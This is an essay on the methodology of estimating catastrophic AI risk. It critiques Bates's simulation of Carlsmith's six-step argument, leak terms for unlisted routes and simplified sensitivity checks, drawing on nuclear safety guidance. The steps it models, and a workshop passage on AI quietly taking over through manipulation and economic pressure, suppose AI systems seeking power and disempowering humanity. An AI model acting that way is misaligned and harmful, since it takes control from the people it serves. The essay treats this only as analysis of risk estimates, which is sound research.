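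An older experiment tested a chain of requirements directly, and its result gives a reason to split such chains into steps. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) let people bet either on drawing one red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag in which 90% were red. Most preferred the seven draws, although their chance of winning was 48% rather than 50%. They seem to have started from the high probability of each draw and not reduced it enough. Estimating each step separately and multiplying would correct this error. Step-by-step estimates that are too low and direct estimates that are too high could both help explain the tenfold gap between the two methods in Bates's survey.

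### A race between catastrophe and alignment

Bates later added time to Carlsmith's model. Multiplying the survey's mean values gave a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, and the version with time gave 6.7%. Both versions used the same mean probabilities for Carlsmith's steps, so the difference came from the added structure and its timing assumptions.

In the original chain, catastrophe happens whenever all the steps occur. In Bates's version, the AI catastrophe must also come before a complete solution to alignment and before any other disaster, such as a pandemic, a permanent totalitarian regime or the deliberate misuse of AI, because either would prevent it. A simulation compares the timing of these events thousands of times, taking the times for AI events and alignment from the survey.

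The survey's median dates are 2054 to 2057 for catastrophe, depending on how Bates asked the question, and 2060 for alignment. A model that used only these medians would always have alignment arrive too late, even though about a fifth of the responses put it first. For example, suppose catastrophe is equally likely to take 10, 30 or 50 years, and alignment 20, 40 or 60. The medians are 30 and 40 years, yet alignment comes first in three of the nine combinations. Removing those cases would lower a 9.8% risk to 6.5%.

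Bates's change is equivalent to adding one more required step, "nothing else comes first", with a value of about 68%. The resulting reduction is justified only if respondents hadn't already allowed for the possibility of something else coming first in their other answers. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment in time might already have given a low probability that AI will disempower humanity. Bates tried to avoid this overlap by having the original chain cover only trivially easy alignment and the race cover difficult but possible alignment. Respondents may not have made that distinction, so part of the reduction could come from counting the same possibility twice.

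The fall also overstates how much safer humanity is in the model, because some of the 3.1 points went to other disasters rather than to successful alignment. Bates acknowledges that alignment may not arrive as a single event that ends all risk. Still, a model with dates can be used to study the effects of timing, and the original can't. In Bates's simulation, moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk by giving researchers more time.

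### Adding an outside view

A team from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project put Carlsmith's chain into Analytica, a program for building models as diagrams. Users can enter their own six values or those of Carlsmith's reviewers, and combine the result with estimates based on broader comparisons. For example, humans displaced many other species by being more intelligent, so a more intelligent AI might displace humans. Other comparisons are based on how often past predictions of human extinction, or of technologies that would transform society, were wrong.

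The user chooses how much weight to give the chain and the outside comparisons. An ordinary average with equal weights lowers Carlsmith's 5.1% to 3.1% if the outside estimate is 1%, and raises it to 12.6% if the outside estimate is 20%. Participants in a workshop on the model suggested equal weights, which would give the comparisons more influence than they had by default.

This average hedges against an error anywhere in the chain, including missing routes. It can't replace adding those routes, because a real alternative route can never lower the estimated risk, while averaging in an outside estimate lowers it whenever that estimate is below the chain's result.

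Workshop participants also discussed routes to catastrophe that don't fit Carlsmith's six steps well. An AI might take over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, without first doing damage that anyone would value at $1 trillion. Rapid technological or social change might lead to disaster even if no AI system sought power. The team considered replacing the six steps with three, covering when advanced AI arrives, how hard alignment is, and whether misaligned AI takes over. The last step would include every way of taking over without listing them. The team also considered a model in which survival requires several things to go right, but left both alternatives for future work.

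### How finely should an analyst split a step?

SaferAI's cyberattack models depend on experts, so each step should be something an expert can estimate. Murray and colleagues argue that small steps are easier to judge because the expert has fewer factors to consider at once. Small steps also make it easier to match each step to a test of AI capabilities and to find where a defence would help most. But experts who judge a large step, such as whether a government's hackers will get into a network, can draw on what they know about past outcomes without listing every method. If the analyst divides that step into particular methods, the estimate will miss any method the analyst leaves out.

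The team therefore stops splitting when experts can estimate each step and the model includes every way AI might affect it. It leaves out steps that merely help an attack, since treating them as requirements would make success look too unlikely. It also avoids adding a step that can fail only for a reason already counted, a kind of double counting that may affect Bates's race. The team usually keeps a large step whole if there are good data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

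When a step is split into alternatives, the estimate also depends on whether someone can try more than one. An attacker might get into a system by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If the two methods have independent chances of 30% and 20%, trying both gives a 44% chance that at least one works. Murray and colleagues treat some alternatives as exclusive. They assume that an attacker who tries to steal data through a hidden internet channel can't then switch to an insider with a USB stick, because the first attempt might expose the operation. With the same two probabilities, an attacker who has to choose one method has at most a 30% chance of success. Treating exclusive methods as if both could be tried would overstate that chance by nearly half, even if both probabilities were right.

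### Allowing for routes that nobody listed

An analyst can add a "leak" term to represent all the causes that aren't in the model. For an OR gate with independent causes, the formula is

P(at least one cause succeeds) = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the listed causes, and λ, the leak, is the probability that something unlisted is enough on its own. If two listed causes have probabilities of 10% and 20%, the total is 28% with no leak and 31.6% with a leak of 5%. For a whole chain with probability P, the total is P + (1 − P) × λ, where λ is now the chance of catastrophe by another route if the listed chain doesn't occur.

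Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak is important and don't claim to have found every path, but they set it to zero for simplicity. If an attack has other routes to success, this makes its estimated probability too low. It can also make the estimated effect of AI too high or too low. Suppose AI raises the listed route's chance of success from 10% to 20%, so the estimated risk doubles. If an unlisted, independent route has a 10% chance of success with or without AI, the true risk rises from 19% to 28%, an increase of about half. If that route is possible only with AI, the true risk rises from 10% to 28%, almost threefold.

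A leak, the probability of catastrophe by routes outside the listed steps, matters most when the modelled risk is very small. If a chain has a probability of 0.01% and the leak is 0.1%, the total is 0.11%, eleven times the modelled figure. More precise values for the listed steps would then hardly improve the estimate. Carlsmith's addition of one or two percentage points implies a leak of roughly 1% to 2%, so the listed steps still contribute most of his total.

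Choosing a value for the leak is difficult, and the car experiment suggests that people will make it too small if they just guess the share of "all other problems". The analyst can at least check what a guess implies. In Carlsmith's model, there is a 13% chance that the AI systems are feasible but nobody has strong incentives to build them. The risk of catastrophe in those cases would have to be 7.7% to add one percentage point to the total. That is close to the 9.9% risk his chain gives when the incentives do exist, so he would need a good reason to think that incentives make so little difference. There is a 31% chance that the incentives are strong but building safe systems is not very difficult, so a risk of only 3.2% in those cases would add the same amount.

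## When does a simplified sensitivity check still tell us something?

A sensitivity check supports a claim only if its result would probably have been different had the claim been false. Even a rough check can meet this standard. For example, recalculating a multi-step estimate with one number changed may settle whether the risk exceeds a limit. But thousands of simulated draws are useless if the method would have produced the same pattern from any data.

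Bayes' rule shows how much passing a check should raise confidence in a claim. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and true claims pass her check 95% of the time. If false claims pass 20% of the time, a pass raises her confidence to 95 / (95 + 20) = 83%. If false claims pass 90% of the time, a pass raises her confidence only to 51%.

### Bates's checks

In Bates's main analysis, about half of the simulated risks were below 3%. Bates then ran the same simulation on four other sets of inputs. The first used only the estimates from the 14 self-described experts. The second used the values from Carlsmith and his ten reviewers, and the third, "Modified Carlsmith", used those same values with the odds raised to match the Future Fund's 15%. The last took Carlsmith's own six values and varied each at random by at most 1%.

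| Data | Result | What a different result could have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 35% to 40% of simulated risks below 3% | The skew came from the non-experts |
| Modified Carlsmith | 35% to 40% below 3% | The skew came from the survey |
| Unadjusted Carlsmith | Low risks much more common than high ones | The skew came from the survey or the adjustments |
| Carlsmith's values, varied by at most 1% | Almost no spread around his 5% | The spreadsheet contained an error |

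The last run tests the implementation. With such small variations, a correct program must give totals between about 4.6% and 5.7%, even if "1%" means a whole percentage point. A long tail of risks near zero would have revealed a mistake in the program. But the run couldn't have detected a bad choice of average or a missing correlation, because neither matters much when the inputs barely vary. Even a perfect correlation between all six inputs would have changed the mean by less than 0.2% of its value.

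A better test of the program would use widely spread inputs with a known answer. If two steps each have a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the arithmetic mean of the products should be 25% when the program draws the two values independently and 41% when it uses the same value for both.

The other three runs test whether the skew depends on the survey data. If Carlsmith's reviewers had closely agreed, for example, their simulated risks would have clustered around one value. The expert run is the weakest test of the three because all 14 experts were also among the 42 respondents in the main analysis. Comparing the experts with the other 28 respondents would have been a cleaner test.

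All three runs still multiply a chain of steps and draw each answer separately, which is enough to skew the result for almost any widely spread answers. A commenter on Bates's essay multiplied six random numbers between 10% and 90%. About 86% of such products are below 3%, although the numbers contain no information about AI. The three runs therefore can't show that the real risk is probably low. Bates also tried merging steps until four remained, which made very low risks somewhat rarer, but this version also drew each answer separately.

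Bates did two further runs at readers' request, and these were more revealing. The first multiplied each respondent's own answers instead of mixing answers from different people. The arithmetic mean rose from 9.65% to about 17.3%, although missing answers make these figures slightly hard to compare. Bates thought an error of this size was tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten, but it moved the survey's mean from below the Future Fund's 15% estimate to above it.

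The second run removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers at each step. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%, and very low risks became much rarer. Bates agreed that this was an important limitation. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on a few extreme answers at each step, which none of the original checks showed.

### Totals that match a target

Bates chose the multiplier of 1.5 to bring the average risk in Modified Carlsmith close to the Future Fund's 15%, so the match doesn't support the fund's estimate. If Carlsmith had put step 3, the difficulty of building safe systems, at 20% instead of 40%, Bates could still have reached 15% by multiplying the odds by about 2.2. To test the fund's figure, Bates would have needed a multiplier from another source, such as people who had answered both Carlsmith's questions and the fund's.

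Part of the run is still useful despite the choice of target. The run kept the reviewers' disagreement, so someone who accepts 15% as the average can learn from the proportion of simulated risks below 3%.

An analyst can also make results look better supported by choosing the main analysis after seeing them. Modified Carlsmith's geometric mean lay between those of the two survey runs, so Bates could have relabelled it as the main analysis and claimed that the survey runs, as checks on either side, confirmed it. Bates had chosen the full survey before seeing any results and rejected this relabelling as dishonest. One of any three different results must fall in the middle, so its position is no evidence that it is right.

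### Bounds that hold in one direction

A simplified estimate can settle a question if the analyst knows the direction of its error. In the storm example, nobody had data on how often the crew would fail to restore power. Assuming the crew always fails gives an upper bound on the total risk of 10% × 5% = 0.5%. An owner who accepts any risk below 1% therefore doesn't need an estimate for the crew. The bound doesn't help an owner whose limit is 0.15%, because the true risk could be above or below that limit.

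The 2017 edition of the NRC guidance describes three kinds of rough analysis for risks that a plant's main model leaves out. A bounding analysis assumes the worst credible outcome and the highest credible likelihood. It might assume that every fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that sprinklers never help. A conservative analysis also overstates the risk, but by less. It might use a high rate of operator error where a bounding analysis would assume that operators always fail. If the risk still looks too high to ignore, the analyst can try a realistic but limited analysis. The guidance warns against combining conservative assumptions with overly optimistic ones, since the errors may partly cancel.

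Dropping a required step makes an estimate too high and ignoring a positive correlation makes it too low, so an analyst who does both may have neither an upper nor a lower bound on the risk. For example, the two inputs from earlier sections are either both 20% or both 60%, and a third, unrelated step could also be required. An analyst who treats the pair as independent and drops the third step gets 16%. The correct risk is 18% if the third step has a probability of 90%, but 12% if it has a probability of 60%.

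Small omissions can also add up. As a general rule, the NRC allows analysts to drop an accident sequence if it contributes less than 1% of the core damage frequency for that hazard, as long as all the dropped sequences together contribute less than 5%. Without the combined limit, an analyst could divide a serious sequence into many small ones and drop them all.

The guidance also suggests a minimum probability for combinations of human errors. Multiplying the probabilities of individual errors can understate the risk, because the errors may have a common cause that the model leaves out, such as an operator falling ill. For example, if an accident requires three operator errors, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, multiplying them gives one in a billion. The guidance therefore suggests using at least 1 in 100,000 for all the human errors in a sequence combined, unless a detailed study of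 their dependence justifies dropping the sequence on the basis of a lower figure. An analyst can use a minimum like this when she suspects a correlation but can't estimate it.

### Break-even values

An analyst can also start with the total that would change a decision and work backwards to the input that would produce it. In a chain, this break-even value is

current value × (threshold / current total).

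Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate would fall to 3% if he lowered step 3 from 40% to about 23%. The table gives each step's break-even values for totals of 3% and 10%, with the other steps held fixed.

| Step | Carlsmith's value | Value for a total of 3% | Value for a total of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI systems become feasible | 65% | 38% | Impossible |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 47% | Impossible |
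| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 23% | 78% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 38% | Impossible |
| 5. They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 23% | 78% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 55% | Impossible |

A reader who accepts the other five values and puts step 3 between 30% and 50% can conclude that the total is above 3% without being more precise. She doesn't need to specify a distribution for step 3 either, as long as she is confident that its mean is above 23% and the inputs are unrelated. The last column shows that someone who thinks the total is at least 10% can't get there by disagreeing with Carlsmith about incentives alone.

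These break-even values give a false sense of safety if one mistake affects several steps. Lowering each of Carlsmith's six values by a relative 8.6% also reduces the total to 3%. The break-even values also depend on the question. Setting step 1 to 100% raises the total to 7.9%, so step 3 has to fall to about 15% before the total reaches 3%.

### Comparing options

An uncertain input may have no effect on a comparison if it multiplies the risk under both options. Suppose the plant's owner can either buy a second generator or train the crew. Each generator has a 5% chance of failing in a storm. If we assume for simplicity that they fail independently, both fail in 0.25% of storms. Training would lower the crew's chance of failure from 20% to 2%.

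| Assumptions | Risk with a second generator | Risk with a trained crew |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.005% | 0.01% |
| Power cut three times as likely (30%) | 0.015% | 0.03% |
| Generator four times as likely to fail (20%) | 0.08% | 0.04% |

An error in the estimated chance of a power cut doesn't affect whether training the crew or buying another generator is safer, because it changes both risks in the same proportion. An error in the generator's estimated chance of failure can reverse the order. That probability enters the calculation once for training but twice for another generator, where a fourfold error becomes sixteenfold. Whether either option is worth its price still depends on the absolute risk, including the chance of a power cut.

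Comparisons between hazards are also unreliable if analysts use more conservative assumptions for one hazard than for another. NRC notes that analyses of fires and external hazards can be much more conservative than analyses of equipment failures inside the plant. Adding the results gives a conservative total, but fires may look like the main danger only because the assumptions about them were more conservative. NRC recommends giving decision makers the separate results as well as the total, so that they can see where the conservative assumptions matter.

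### Choosing what to study

Engineers often rank components by their risk achievement worth, which is the risk when a component has failed divided by the ordinary risk. In a single chain, this is 1 divided by the probability of the step. In the storm example, it is 1 / 0.05 = 20 for the generator and 1 / 0.2 = 5 for the crew. The generator ranks higher, although its failure probability comes from 1,000 test starts and the crew's is a guess. The measure helps engineers find failures that would greatly increase risk, but it doesn't show which inputs have the weakest evidence.

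The rankings are also less certain than they look. In *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, Borgonovo and Smith let the inputs vary in a model of NASA lunar missions, and the measure's ranges for different events overlapped so much that an analyst couldn't be sure which events were important. They propose dividing the mean risk given a failure by the overall mean risk, with both means accounting for the uncertainty. This ratio equals the usual measure if the inputs are unrelated and fixed at their means, but can differ when components depend on the same uncertain input.

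To choose research topics, the analyst needs to consider both how much an input affects the estimate and how wrong that input could plausibly be. Total sensitivity indices combine the two if she has distributions for the inputs. A simpler alternative is to compare each input's break-even value with its plausible range. In the storm example, this comparison pointed to the crew as the topic to research.

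Bates's recommendation to study step 5, whether an AI that people have lost control of could disempower humanity, depends less on the extreme answers than the headline risk of 1.6% does. After Bates removed the extreme answers, step 5 was the only step where the remaining answers still differed by a factor of ten or more, so someone who distrusts the extreme answers still has a reason to study it first.

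### What nuclear regulators allow

The original 2009 edition of NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* explains when a point estimate can stand in for the mean. The main obstacle is the state-of-knowledge correlation. Following advice from EPRI, the guidance allows the analyst to use the point estimate if none of the combinations of failures that determine the result contains events whose probabilities rest on the same data.

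NRC acknowledges that checking these combinations may take too much work to be practical. The preferred method is to identify the related inputs and simulate them together. Deng likewise recommends sampling whenever possible.

Borgonovo and Smith warn that real models may not meet the conditions under which mean inputs give the mean risk, especially the conditions that each probability depends on its own parameter and that the uncertainties about these parameters are independent.

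Comparing the mean with a limit still gives some protection against high risks. The NRC notes that the mean in typical nuclear models lies around the 70th to 80th percentile, so the risk is more likely to be below it than above it. Its guidance also considers using a high percentile, such as the 95th, but notes that analysts usually pay little attention to the tails when they choose distributions. A 95th percentile may therefore depend on a part of the curve that nobody has examined closely.

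The guidance recommends rerunning the analysis with the alternatives when there are competing models of some part of a plant. The US standard also says analysts should examine key assumptions both individually and in logical combinations. Suppose the generator has a 3% chance of failing in a storm under one flooding model and a 9% chance under another. The total risk is 0.06% under the first model and 0.18% under the second. The equally weighted average is 0.12%, below the owner's limit of 0.15%. An owner who trusts the weights can act on the average, but the separate results show that finding out which model is right could change the decision.

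AI developers have no comparable rules. The Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what such modelling should involve. Anyone who publishes a simplified check of an AI risk estimate therefore has to explain what effect the simplification had.

### Reporting a simplified check

A short report on Modified Carlsmith could look like this:

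| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | If AGI is invented, the risk of catastrophe from loss of control is more likely than not below 3% |
| Fixed input | Step 1, that the AI systems become feasible, at 100% |
| Rescaled inputs | Steps 2 to 6, with their odds multiplied by 1.5 to bring the total to about 15% |
| Broken dependence | Links between one reviewer's answers, and between the date AI arrives and the later risks |
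| Discarded evidence | Differences in how well the reviewers could support each value |
| Likely direction of error | Mean too low if some reviewers are more worried than others at every step; proportion below 3% too high or too low, depending on the target |
| Result that would contradict the claim | Fewer than half of the simulated risks below 3% |
| Actual result | 35% to 40% below 3% |

By this standard, the check contradicts Bates's claim that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, and so does the expert run, which gave a similar proportion. Bates presented both as support for the main argument, and they do support the weaker claim that low simulated risks are common and a few high ones raise the average. But about half of the simulated risks fell below 3% only in the full survey.

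The stronger claim requires a median below 3%, and the median in this run was higher. Restoring the correlation between each reviewer's answers probably wouldn't bring it below 3%. If the logarithms of the inputs follow bell curves, a positive correlation spreads out the totals but leaves the median unchanged.

The claim could still hold with a lower target for the average risk. If Bates had raised the odds by less, more of the simulated risks would have fallen below 3%, possibly more than half. The result therefore counts against the claim for someone who accepts the Future Fund's 15% as the average risk. Someone who thinks the average is much lower would need to rerun the check with their own figure.
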